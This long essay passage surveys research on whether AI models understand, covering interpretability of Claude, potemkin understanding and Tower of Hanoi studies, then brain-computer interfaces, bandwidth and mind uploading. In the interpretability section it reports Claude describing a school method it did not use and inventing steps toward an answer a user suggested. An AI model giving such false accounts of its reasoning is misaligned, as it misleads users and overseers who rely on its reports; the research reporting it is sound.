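Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the orbit network's failure to how it received the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001. The map of space it learned was too rough to work out the distances it needed to compute gravity.

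Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give a planet's next position as approximately

next = 2 × current − previous + a × Δt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity at the current position. Two positions are therefore enough. A network limited to two encoded the gravitational force almost exactly (R² about 0.999). A network that could use 100 positions encoded the force less accurately, at about 0.9, but it encoded the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly.

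Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses in the seventeenth century, decades before Newton explained them. The network with the longer memory had found Kepler's regularity, and it made better long-range predictions than the one that computed forces. So networks can learn real regularities in the world from prediction. They learn whatever description predicts the training data best, and that description may stop working when conditions change. An ellipse no longer predicts a planet's path once another star passes close by, but the law of gravity still applies. The simulations in this study were simpler than Vafa's, however, and its probes could find only quantities the researchers already knew to look for.

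Newer tests are designed to distinguish finding a law from fitting a curve. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a language model chooses its own experiments in a simulated world with a hidden force law. It gets one score for predicting new paths and another for how well its explanation matches a human-written one. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) uses a simulated room with three movable balls and changes one familiar law at a time, so a model that repeats the textbook laws will be wrong.

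### Steps inside a language model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a partial copy of the model from "features", units that each tend to become active for one recognisable thing, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "grab it". They traced which features affected which others as the model answered a prompt, then checked the result by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

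In one experiment, Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with those for "capital" to produce "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas activity with California activity, the answer became "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised the sentence would not have changed its answer this way. The researchers also found a weaker direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using both reasoning and association.

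Claude also planned ahead when it wrote verse. The first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", and before Claude started the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Although training rewards a model only for predicting the next fragment of text, a good guess about how a line will end helps the model predict the words in the middle.

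In one experiment, Claude added 36 and 59 by using one set of features to estimate the size of the total and another to work out that a 6 and a 9 produce a last digit of 5. Together these gave 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. It had probably learned that explanation from people's writing and its actual method from being trained to get sums right.

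People also give false accounts of their own thinking. In a study that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers tended to choose the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings, then said they had chosen it for its quality. Claude's false account therefore doesn't show that it can't add, but it does make a model's description of its own reasoning weak evidence of what the model did. Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, includes a worse case, in which Claude started from an answer a user had suggested and made up steps that led to it.

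Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the partial copy doesn't behave exactly like the original. The examples show that a language model can use intermediate concepts and plans, but not how often it does.

### Concepts that models can define but not use

When a student defines a haiku correctly, a teacher usually assumes the student can recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption is safe only because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. They call a set of questions a "keystone" if any person who answers all of them correctly must understand the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages, if it answers the keystone questions correctly but still gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

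Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, it still failed 40 per cent of the tasks that asked it to produce or edit an example, with the same rate for each type. It also misclassified about 28 per cent of examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 because the researchers doubled the figure so that guessing would score 1. In one case GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then, when asked, answered that the word didn't rhyme.

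The main weakness is that no people took the same tests. Mancoridis and colleagues judged that nobody who understood the concepts would make such mistakes, and the rhyme example supports that judgment. But students often recite definitions they can't apply, so the human failure rate could be well above zero.

In another experiment, models produced either an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and later had to classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 per cent of cases. Two models that reason at length before answering did so far less often: OpenAI's o3-mini in fewer than 2 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 2 per cent. Yet DeepSeek-R1 failed 52 per cent of the editing tasks, so reasoning made its answers more consistent but not reliably correct.

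All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have published the same test on models from 2026. Such delays are common. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how far the models in academic studies trail the best ones available, though it cautions that an old model doesn't make a finding false. The closest recent evidence is mixed. Models that finish 27-hour software tasks must apply many concepts correctly, but METR still found models worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The gap between defining concepts and using them has probably narrowed fastest where a program can check the answer.

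### The Tower of Hanoi

The study that drew the most public argument was *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), from Apple. It gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty the researchers could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another with the help of a third, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes

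2ⁿ − 1

moves. The models did well with few disks, then began to collapse at seven or eight, which require 127 and 255 moves. Supplying the method for solving the puzzle didn't help. Past a certain difficulty the models also produced less reasoning, although they had room for more.

Critics quickly found faults in the study's design. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that similar models were very accurate when asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. On this view, the models knew the solution and failed only at writing out every move. But the program is in many textbooks, so a model might have recalled it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that some versions of River Crossing, another puzzle in the study, have no solution. Models solved very large versions that do have one, but they still struggled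 with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks.

A little arithmetic suggests that the collapse is less revealing than it looks. If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes M moves without error with probability

p^M

| Disks | Moves | Success at 99% per move | Success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
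| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Shojaee and colleagues answered the complaint about length by pointing out that the first mistake came early, after about 40 moves with eight disks and within about 100 with ten. A shortage of space for the answer could not have caused mistakes that early. But a mistake every 40 to 100 moves is an error rate of 1 to 2.5 per cent, which is enough by itself to produce a collapse at around seven disks. A person writing out the 255 moves for eight disks by hand might do no better.

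Random slips explain only some of the failures. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let a model make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but it still failed at the same point. Its choices were neither random nor correct, and it seemed to have settled on a wrong pattern. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues at Cognizant used a language model to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, which took more than a million moves, without a mistake. They gave the model the strategy, asked for each move separately, and had several runs vote on it. Voting removes only mistakes that the runs don't share, so most of the individual runs' errors must have been slips.

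*LEAD* (2026) also gives models the strategy, and records separately whether they chose the wrong move or lost track of the pieces. This is better than a single score because a model that forgets where a disk is may still understand the puzzle. By late 2026 it was no longer tenable to conclude from the Apple study, as many readers had, that these models can't reason through long problems. The narrower finding, that a model can have the right method and still fail to follow it reliably, fits both the puzzle results and the misused definitions.

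### Degrees of understanding

These mixed results make it hard to give a yes-or-no answer about whether today's models understand. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead propose three levels of understanding.

- **Conceptual understanding** requires a feature that connects the different forms in which one thing appears. Claude's features for largeness are an example, since they become active for the idea in several languages.
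- **Understanding the state of the world** requires links between features that capture facts, and that keep up as the facts change. The Texas features and the Othello board belong here.
- **Principled understanding** requires a compact procedure that replaces a list of separate facts.

The clearest case of the last level comes from networks that learn addition on a clock face, where the count returns to zero after reaching some number. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on about a third of all the sums on a clock with 113 numbers. It soon memorised those sums but failed on the others. Much later in training it began to get nearly all of them right. Inside, it had learned to treat each number as an angle and to combine angles using rules such as

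cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Nobody had given it any trigonometry. A network that does this has stopped recombining its training examples in any useful sense of the phrase.

Beckmann and Queloz add that language models, unlike people, run many different mechanisms in parallel, as Claude did with its two routes to a sum. This would explain why a model can define a rhyme scheme and then break it, since one mechanism may produce the definition and another the poem. Finding a principled procedure in a network therefore doesn't show that the network will use it every time. These levels of understanding lead to different predictions, so they do more than relabel what engineers find inside networks, as a critic might object. A network with the procedure for clock addition gets new sums right, while one with only a list does not.

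None of the three levels requires consciousness, so they cover only part of what people mean by "understanding". Tests such as those with definitions and puzzles measure whether a model uses concepts correctly, and by 2026 the best models often do, though less evenly than a person with the same knowledge. The experiments on Othello and Claude measure whether a model has internal states that represent things. They count against Searle's claim that a computer's symbols represent something only because people interpret them that way. Changing the state for Texas changed Claude's answer predictably, whether or not anyone had labelled that state. Searle could still say that the state is connected only to other symbols, such as "Austin", and not to the actual place. Training on images weakens that reply but doesn't refute it, because images also reach the model as numbers.

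None of these experiments can show whether a model consciously grasps a meaning. People who think Claude has experiences and people who think it has none would both expect the answer to change from Austin to Sacramento.

### Solving as a proxy for understanding

In September 2026, days after OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They agreed that language models can now solve major open problems in many fields. But they wrote that solving problems is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of conceptual understanding and insight (홍, 2026, *"AI 수학풀이, 인류 지적활동 위협"⋯필즈상 25인의 경고*). They fear that the "mass production" of proofs endangers the human culture that produces this insight (Howlett, 2026, *25 winners of math’s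 ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*). Over 7,000 people signed within a week.

The declaration is about what people understand and does not address whether a model understands its own proofs, but it applies the argument about keystones to the hardest problems. When only people solved such problems, a solution was good evidence of new insight, because nobody could find one without it. Machines may be able to find solutions without that insight, in which case a proof would no longer show that anyone, human or machine, has understood why the theorem is true.

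Failed attempts can also bring insight. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about eleven. He failed, but he discovered that taking differences between successive nth powers, then differences between those, and so on, eventually produces a constant sequence. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, Cohn (2026) argues that understanding also has practical value, because people who lack it can't work out which questions they need answered. If he is right, a machine that only supplies answers will be less useful than it seems.

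Others think the medallists idealise their profession. The computational biologist Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, agrees that AI companies don't share the goal of understanding, but says mathematicians don't live up to it either, since they have often neglected their students and ideas. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), replies that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, and even as a proof. The classification of finite simple groups is already too long for any one person to absorb, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret the output of machines in the same way. But the people who wrote the classification could explain their reasons to one another, and a machine's proof may come with no such explanation.

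## Connecting brains to machines

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Elon Musk think people can keep up with such machines by connecting their brains to them. Kurzweil would use nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's finest blood vessels. He predicted in Scientific American that they would make neurons fire or stop them from firing, and change the connections between neurons. He forecasts that in the 2030s nanobots will link the brain to the cloud, making the added computing part of a person's own thinking.

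Musk co-founded Neuralink in 2016 to build a faster channel between people and machines. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes his reason, that "you just can't communicate through your fingers". Silicon Valley calls the hoped-for result "the Merge". Neuralink's first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, can move a cursor with his implant, which reads from his brain but writes nothing back. Vance, in *The Merge*, nevertheless describes him as having AI "fused right into his brain".

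### From an electrode to a word

People who are paralysed can often still try to speak or move, and the neurons that used to control their muscles still fire. An electrode close to one of these neurons picks up a small voltage change each time the neuron fires. A brain-computer interface counts these changes and uses them to estimate what the person was trying to do.

Willett, Kunz and colleagues (2023), in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis*, describe the steps for speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network takes the latest counts from all the electrodes and gives a probability for each phoneme, or basic sound of English. A language model then helps to find the sentence W with the highest score, which is roughly

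score(W) = ln P(sounds of W, given the neural activity) + α ln P(W)

where P(W) is how likely the sentence is in ordinary English and α sets how much that counts. Suppose the network slightly favours "b" over "p", two sounds that people make with closed lips, and the choice is between "bay the bill" and "pay the bill". The second wins because hardly anyone says the first.

Much of the system's accuracy comes from this correction. Willett's network got 19.7 per cent of phonemes wrong, so if errors were independent, a four-phoneme word would be right only about 42 per cent of the time. With the language model, 76 per cent of words were right. The risk is that the model produces a fluent sentence the person never meant. Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues warn in their review of the field, *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), that knowledge of language can outweigh the evidence from the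 brain.

Moving a cursor takes simpler arithmetic. The program can calculate

v = M × r

where r is the list of firing rates, v is the cursor's velocity and M is a table of weights. To find M, researchers ask the person to imagine moving towards targets on a screen and fit the weights to the results.

Both kinds of decoder go out of date because the recorded activity drifts. Willett's team spent an average of 140 minutes per test day collecting new examples and retraining the network.

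### Inside the cortex, on its surface or in a vein

The most accurate results come from electrodes inside the cortex. The arrays in the main speech trials are 3.2 millimetres square and have 64 electrodes that reach 1.5 millimetres into the brain. Each electrode records one or a few neurons. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (Card, Wairagkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a five-hour operation in which surgeons opened a 5-by-5-centimetre window in a man's skull to place four arrays. Cables run from sockets on his head to a cart of computers. Neuralink instead uses flexible threads, which a robot inserts, and a wireless transmitter under the scalp.

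Electrodes on the brain's surface don't pierce it, but each picks up the combined activity of many neurons. The 2026 review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* describes a surface array that turned one person's attempted speech into text at 78 words a minute, with a quarter of the words wrong. Implants that do simpler jobs can last for years. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, another 2026 review, reports that one person with advanced paralysis used an implant at home for about seven years.

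Synchron, an American company, makes an implant called the Stentrode that doctors can insert without opening the skull. They push the device, a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, up through a vein in the neck until it lies beside the motor cortex. Placing it there makes surgery easier but weakens the signal. The first two users typed about 14 and 20 characters a minute, using the implant to click, but they needed an eye tracker to move the cursor.

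Methods that need no surgery are slower still or impractical outside a laboratory. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, a 2026 study, people pointing at targets with a commercial headband managed 0.3 to 0.5 bits a second. The same people managed 4.8 to 6.4 with an ordinary mouse. Magnetic scanners pick up more detail than electrodes on the scalp, but they fill a shielded room.

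Ultrasound can track blood flow in the brain, but blood flow rises a second or more after neurons become active. This signal is fast enough to show which way a monkey plans to move, but too slow to follow individual speech sounds. The skull also distorts and absorbs the sound waves, so the sharpest recordings have needed an opening or an artificial window in the bone.

### What the speech trials achieved

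Willett's participant, a woman, and Card's, a man, both had ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. Surgeons placed twice as many electrodes in the man's speech-controlling brain area as in the woman's. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports on the same man after nearly two years. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could use such implants by only imagining speech.

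The table gives results with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, when participants spoke or imagined sentences that researchers had chosen.

| Trial | People | Electrodes | Words a minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues, 2023 | 1 | 128 in the useful area | 62 | 23.8% |
| Card and colleagues, 2024 | 1 | 256 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Kunz and colleagues, 2025, imagined speech | 2 | 256 each | not given | 26–54% |
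| Card and colleagues, 2026, with voice | 1 | 256 | 30.6 | under 1% |
| Card and colleagues, 2026, silent | 1 | 256 | 49.7 | 3.5% |

The fall in errors between 2023 and 2024 is larger than the extra electrodes would explain. When Willett and colleagues reanalysed their data with different numbers of electrodes, each doubling cut the error rate by 43 per cent. At that rate, 256 electrodes would give an error rate of about 14 per cent, but Card's team got 2.5 per cent. However, the man spoke at half the woman's speed, and differences between the two patients or between the decoders could also account for part of the gain.

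The home results are the best evidence that an implant can be useful outside a laboratory. The man's carers spent about 20 minutes each day connecting the equipment, and he could then use it without researchers present. He used it for more than 3,800 hours, kept a full-time job and communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute. He rated 53 per cent of the sentences as exactly right at first and corrected another 13 per cent himself. Since his sentences averaged about 11 words, 53 per cent implies that roughly 94 per cent of individual words were right. That is accurate enough for conversation, but lower than the headline figure of 99 per cent, which comes from reading prompts aloud at about half the speed.

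Results are weaker for some of the people who need an interface most. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026), a survey, lists a trial with a locked-in participant, someone who is conscious but almost completely paralysed. The word error rate was 22 per cent with a 50-word vocabulary and 48 per cent in the best session with an unrestricted vocabulary.

Text also loses the tone of a voice. Maitreyee Wairagkar and colleagues converted neural activity directly into sound, which let a participant stress a word or sing a simple melody. In 2025, listeners who transcribed the speech got about 44 per cent of the words wrong. A newer version cut this to about 5 per cent, though in a test on recorded brain activity rather than in live conversation.

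### Reading words that nobody tries to say

An interface that could read thoughts directly might spare users the slow work of trying to move paralysed muscles. Kunz and colleagues recorded brain activity in four people, including the participants in Willett's and Card's trials, while they tried to say words, imagined saying them, heard them or read them silently. Imagined words produced much the same pattern in the motor cortex as attempted words, but weaker. A separate component of the activity showed whether the person intended to speak.

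Three of the four participants then used imagined speech to produce sentences live. With a vocabulary of 50 words, between 14 and 33 per cent of the words were wrong. Participants preferred this method because it took less effort, and Kunz and colleagues think it could eventually reach normal speaking speed.

The researchers also looked for inner speech that participants had not been asked to produce. When two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen, the decoder produced rising numbers. But when participants thought freely, for example about a favourite film quotation, it produced mostly gibberish. Some thoughts may not consist of words, and others may not reach the motor cortex as a clear sequence. The trial is therefore evidence that a decoder can read deliberate inner speech and a few verbal habits, but not that it can read thoughts in general.

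A decoder trained only on attempted speech could partly read imagined speech, which raises a privacy problem. One safeguard kept the decoder off until the participant imagined a chosen password phrase. The system was 98.75 per cent accurate at detecting whether the participant had imagined it.

### Companies, approvals and failures

Neuralink has put implants in more people than most academic programmes have. Arbaugh received his implant on 28 January 2024, eight years after an accident left him paralysed from the neck down. Within weeks, many of its threads had slipped out of his cortex, and the company rewrote its software to get more information from the electrodes that still worked. It then reported that he could select targets at 8 bits a second, compared with about 10 for its engineers using a mouse. Card's participant reached 2.9 bits a second on a similar test, with electrodes in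 the speech area instead of the hand area.

On 25 November 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed it to start a pivotal trial, which provides the main evidence for approving a device. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, reports that the trial is for people with ALS and that the company says it has had more than 30 participants so far. Neuralink did not say how large the trial would be or how long it would last. The implant is still experimental and not approved for sale in the United States.

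Its American competitors have made different compromises. Synchron reported in 2024 that none of six US participants had died or suffered lasting disability because of its device in the first year. Precision Neuroscience makes a thin film with 1,024 electrodes that lies on the brain's surface, and in April 2025 the FDA cleared it for up to 30 days of use. Paradromics, whose electrodes go into the cortex, received permission in November 2025 for a speech trial that would start with two people.

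China's NEO system is less ambitious but further along with regulators. Its eight electrodes rest on the membrane around the brain, and people with spinal injuries use it to close an air-powered glove by imagining a grip. Eight electrodes are enough to detect an imagined grip, but decoding a sentence would take far more. China's medical regulator approved the system for sale in March 2026.

Merge Labs is the company with aims closest to Kurzweil's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, co-founded it, and it launched in January 2026 with about $250 million. It is trying to exchange information with neurons using ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes. This approach might one day reach far more of the brain without surgery, but the company began as a research laboratory, with no device ready for patients.

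### The bandwidth argument

Musk's case depends on the claim that people think much faster than they can speak or type. Zheng and Meister tried to measure how fast people get information in and out. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question that could equally well go either way. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so

bits per second = words per minute × 5 characters × 1 bit / 60

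Applying their formula to the implants gives figures that can be compared with ordinary typing and speech.

| Activity | Words a minute | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| Willett's implant | 62 | 5.2 |
| Card's implant at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Average typing | 51 | 4.3 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Clear speech | 160 | 13.3 |

The implants already match the average typing speed found in a Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers (The New York Times, 2024). Healthy people could be more than twice as fast as either implant by dictating to a phone.

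The speed of fingers and tongues might limit all these figures, so Zheng and Meister also looked at tasks that separate perception from movement. In blindfold contests, a player studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, and one champion memorized it in 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. Solving it took about as long as studying it, but if hand speed were the limit, players should need much less time to look than to move. Memory champions take in shuffled cards at about 18 bits a second and strings of binary digits at about 5.

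Zheng and Meister conclude that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second, although the senses collect about a billion. They predict that Elon Musk would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he used, so he might as well use a telephone. In their view, the feeling of having much richer thoughts than one can express is an illusion that arises because people could think any of a thousand things in the next second, and so feel as if they were thinking them all.

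The figure of 10 bits a second is only a rough average. The paper's list runs from about 5 to 50, and puts speech at 39 by one method and about 13 by another that takes more account of how well a listener can predict the next word from the conversation. The argument holds even with an error of this size, because Musk and Kurzweil hope for improvements of thousands or millions of times.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking. Counting those would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found their argument convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones that matter for working with AI.

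Matt Angle, who runs Paradromics and so has a stake in the answer, makes two better points in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. The first is that a slow message can still need a detailed recording. A speed camera has to take a sharp photograph to read a number plate, although the number takes only a few bytes. This is a good reason to add electrodes, and Willett's falling error rates support the argument.

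He also argues that people want more from a body than the ability to give orders. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could control a robotic suit with a few spoken commands. Angle replies that most people would rather move than tell a machine to move for them. Describing the posture of 14 groups of joints, each with ten possible positions, ten times a second takes

14 × log₂ 10 × 10 ≈ 465 bits a second

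which is far above 10. But this is a case for restoring movement and sensation. It gives healthy people, who already have both, no reason to expect faster thought.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) attributes the limit partly to the need for consent. A word can become active in someone's brain because they are about to say it, or because they have just read it or decided against it. A better recording picks up the word in all three cases, so the person still has to confirm whether they mean to say it. Jiang expects large early gains where an interface bypasses damaged nerves, then diminishing returns. He grants that nobody has measured whether a faster stream of plans or meanings exists inside the brain, so Zheng and Meister's estimate isn't conclusive.

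Kurzweil's approach might get around the limit, because he wants to enlarge the part of the brain that thinks, not just speed up its messages. About 200 million nerve fibres connect the brain's two halves. Zheng and Meister estimate that a typical neuron in the cortex carries 10 bits a second, so those fibres could carry some 2 billion bits a second, even though the whole person acts on about 10. A machine joined to the brain as closely as the two halves are to each other would therefore not have to send its work through speech.

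The number of connections would then become the obstacle. Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes, and reaching the 200 million connections of the corpus callosum, which links the brain's two halves, would take about 17.6 doublings. At the seven-year doubling time that Stevenson and Kording found for the number of neurons recorded at once, that would take more than 120 years. A useful extension might need far fewer connections than the corpus callosum has, and a new technology could speed up the growth. Still, nothing in the implant trials suggests that such a link will arrive in the 2030s.

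### Why writing lags behind reading

An extension of the brain would also have to send information back to it. The speech implants in these trials only read brain activity, so users look at a screen or listen to find out what the decoder has produced.

Reading brain signals is easier than writing them, partly because reading tolerates mistakes. A decoder can combine hundreds of noisy signals, and a language model can correct errors in the result. An electrode that writes has to affect the right neurons at the right moment, but its current also spreads to neighbouring cells and passing nerve fibres. Optogenetics is much more precise, but researchers must first add a gene that makes the chosen neurons respond to light.

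Researchers also have to know which patterns of activity to write into the brain. To build a speech decoder, they can show someone a sentence and record the activity that follows, but nobody has a similar record of the patterns that would make a person know a fact they have never learned.

Sending signals into the nervous system works best where its layout is simple or a coarse signal is enough. In the inner ear, the position of a nerve ending determines the pitch a person hears, so about 20 electrodes can restore enough hearing to follow speech. Deep brain stimulation eases the tremor of Parkinson's disease with regular pulses that encode no information. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues stimulated a paralysed man's cortex to give him sensations of touch from a robotic hand, and he completed tasks about twice as fast with this feedback as without it.

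Vision is harder. Zheng and Meister call retinal implants "altogether unsuccessful" because all the recipients they knew of were still legally blind and the main manufacturers had closed, but that judgement now looks too harsh. In a 2025 trial of PRIMA, a newer retinal implant, 26 of the 32 people followed for a year could read noticeably smaller letters than before. PRIMA replaces only the light-sensing cells, and the rest of the visual system works as usual. Implants that stimulate the visual cortex directly have produced little more than scattered points of light, and Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists the company's vision trial as "upcoming".

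Skills would be hard to transfer directly from one brain to another. Jiang gives the example of a pianist, whose ability depends on the size and strength of their hands, what those hands feel, and years of correcting errors. The same pattern of cortical activity wouldn't fit another person's hands. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves open whether an interface could transfer facts or abstract ideas, which depend less on the body.

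### From restoring a function to adding one

A speech implant works largely because the brain already encodes speech. The participant in Willett's study had not spoken intelligibly for years, but her cortex still represented the sounds of English by the positions of the tongue and lips. The decoder only had to learn a code her brain had used since childhood. For a new ability, such as searching a database by thought, the brain has no existing code for a decoder to learn.

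Brains can learn new ways to control a machine, within limits. In 2014 Patrick Sadtler and colleagues had monkeys move a cursor using neurons in the motor cortex, then changed how the neurons' activity moved the cursor. The monkeys adapted within a day if the new link used familiar combinations of activity, but learned much less if it required unfamiliar ones. Later experiments showed that monkeys could produce some new combinations after days of practice. A healthy person could therefore probably learn to use an unfamiliar interface, but it would take time, as learning the piano does.

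The balance of risk is also different for people who can speak normally. Before surgery, Card's participant could type about 6 words a minute with a head-controlled mouse, so the implant's 31.6 was a fivefold improvement and worth an operation on his brain. Someone who can speak at 160 words a minute would communicate more slowly through the same implant than by talking.

Kurzweil predicted that implants would improve people's memory and thinking in the 2020s. The closest evidence comes from epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming memories, when eight such patients remembered pictures correctly. Stimulation based on those recordings improved their scores by about a third. But in a 2016 study of 49 patients, Joshua Jacobs and colleagues found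 that simpler stimulation of the hippocampus and a neighbouring region made memory worse.

In healthy people, researchers have tested only stimulation from outside the skull. Shrey Grover and colleagues (2022) passed weak alternating currents through the scalps of adults aged 65 to 88 for 20 minutes a day. After four days their recall of word lists had improved, and the effect lasted at least a month. The gain was real, but it was on one kind of test and in people whose memory had begun to decline with age. Nobody seems to have published a trial in which an implant made a healthy person think better.

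### Whether nanobots exist

No device yet does what Kurzweil's nanobots are supposed to do. The closest is probably one that Deblina Sarkar's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described in November 2025. The group attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into the blood of mice. The cells carried the devices through blood vessel walls to an inflamed spot in the brain, where the devices, powered by infrared light from outside the head, made nearby neurons fire.

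This shows that tiny electronics can reach the brain through the bloodstream without surgery, an important part of the forecast. But the devices can't steer themselves, record from neurons or exchange messages with a computer. They went where inflammation drew the immune cells. Kurzweil's nanobots would have to spread through a healthy human cortex, tell one neuron from another and work for years without blocking a capillary.

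Kurzweil wrote in 2008 that robots of this kind were at least a couple of decades away. Neuralink, which started with electrodes that laboratories already knew how to make, took eight years to reach its first patient and ten to get permission for a pivotal trial. Nobody has a working nanobot interface yet, and even one that started at the end of 2026 and kept Neuralink's pace would not get that permission until late 2036.

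## Whether a merged or copied mind would still be the same person

Better implants and brain scans could not settle whether someone who merges with a machine is still the same person. Moravec and Kurzweil need it to be the same person, because they promise that people themselves will take part in the rise of machine intelligence, not just their successors. In *After Life*, an article adapted from *Mind Children*, Moravec (1989) sees little point in a long life spent listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk.

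### Moravec's operation

He proposes joining the machines through an operation on a conscious patient. A robot surgeon scans the top few millimetres of the brain, writes a program that models this layer, and runs it on a computer beside the bed. The surgeon adjusts the program until its signals match those of the tissue. While the patient holds down a button, electrodes override the layer and feed the program's signals to the rest of the brain, and the patient should notice no difference. Once the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer. When the skull is empty, the surgeon disconnects the computer, the old body dies, and the patient wakes in a new one.

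A reviewer in The New York Review of Books found the gradual method horrific. But it appeals to anyone who thinks that a copy made all at once would be somebody else, because the patient never loses their train of thought.

The operation could still fail in two ways. The patient's experience might disappear during it, or continue but belong to someone new. In *Could You Merge With AI?*, Turner and Schneider (2020) advise considering these possibilities separately, since an uploaded mind could be conscious without being the person it came from.

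### Whether experience would fade

Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks, "qualia". Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that they would survive gradual replacement. He imagines a surgeon swapping neurons one by one for silicon chips, each of which responds to signals exactly as the old neuron did. The brain's pattern of causes and effects stays the same, and so does everything the person says and does. The argument then runs:

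1. Suppose the all-silicon brain at the end has no experience.
2. Then experience either vanishes when one particular neuron goes, or fades along the way.
3. If a single neuron made all the difference, the laws of nature would contain a sudden break unlike any known.
4. If experience fades, somebody halfway along is conscious and thinks clearly, but is wrong about nearly everything they experience.
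5. Conscious, rational beings aren't that badly wrong about their own experience.
6. So the supposition is probably false, and the all-silicon brain has experiences too.

Chalmers imagines the halfway person, Joe, at a basketball game. Joe praises the bright red and yellow uniforms and sincerely believes what he says, but he sees only tepid pink and murky brown.

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), describes a similar patient very differently. As chips replace his brain, his conscious experience shrinks while his behaviour stays the same. Doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to shout that he is going blind, but hears his own voice answer, "I see a red object in front of me."

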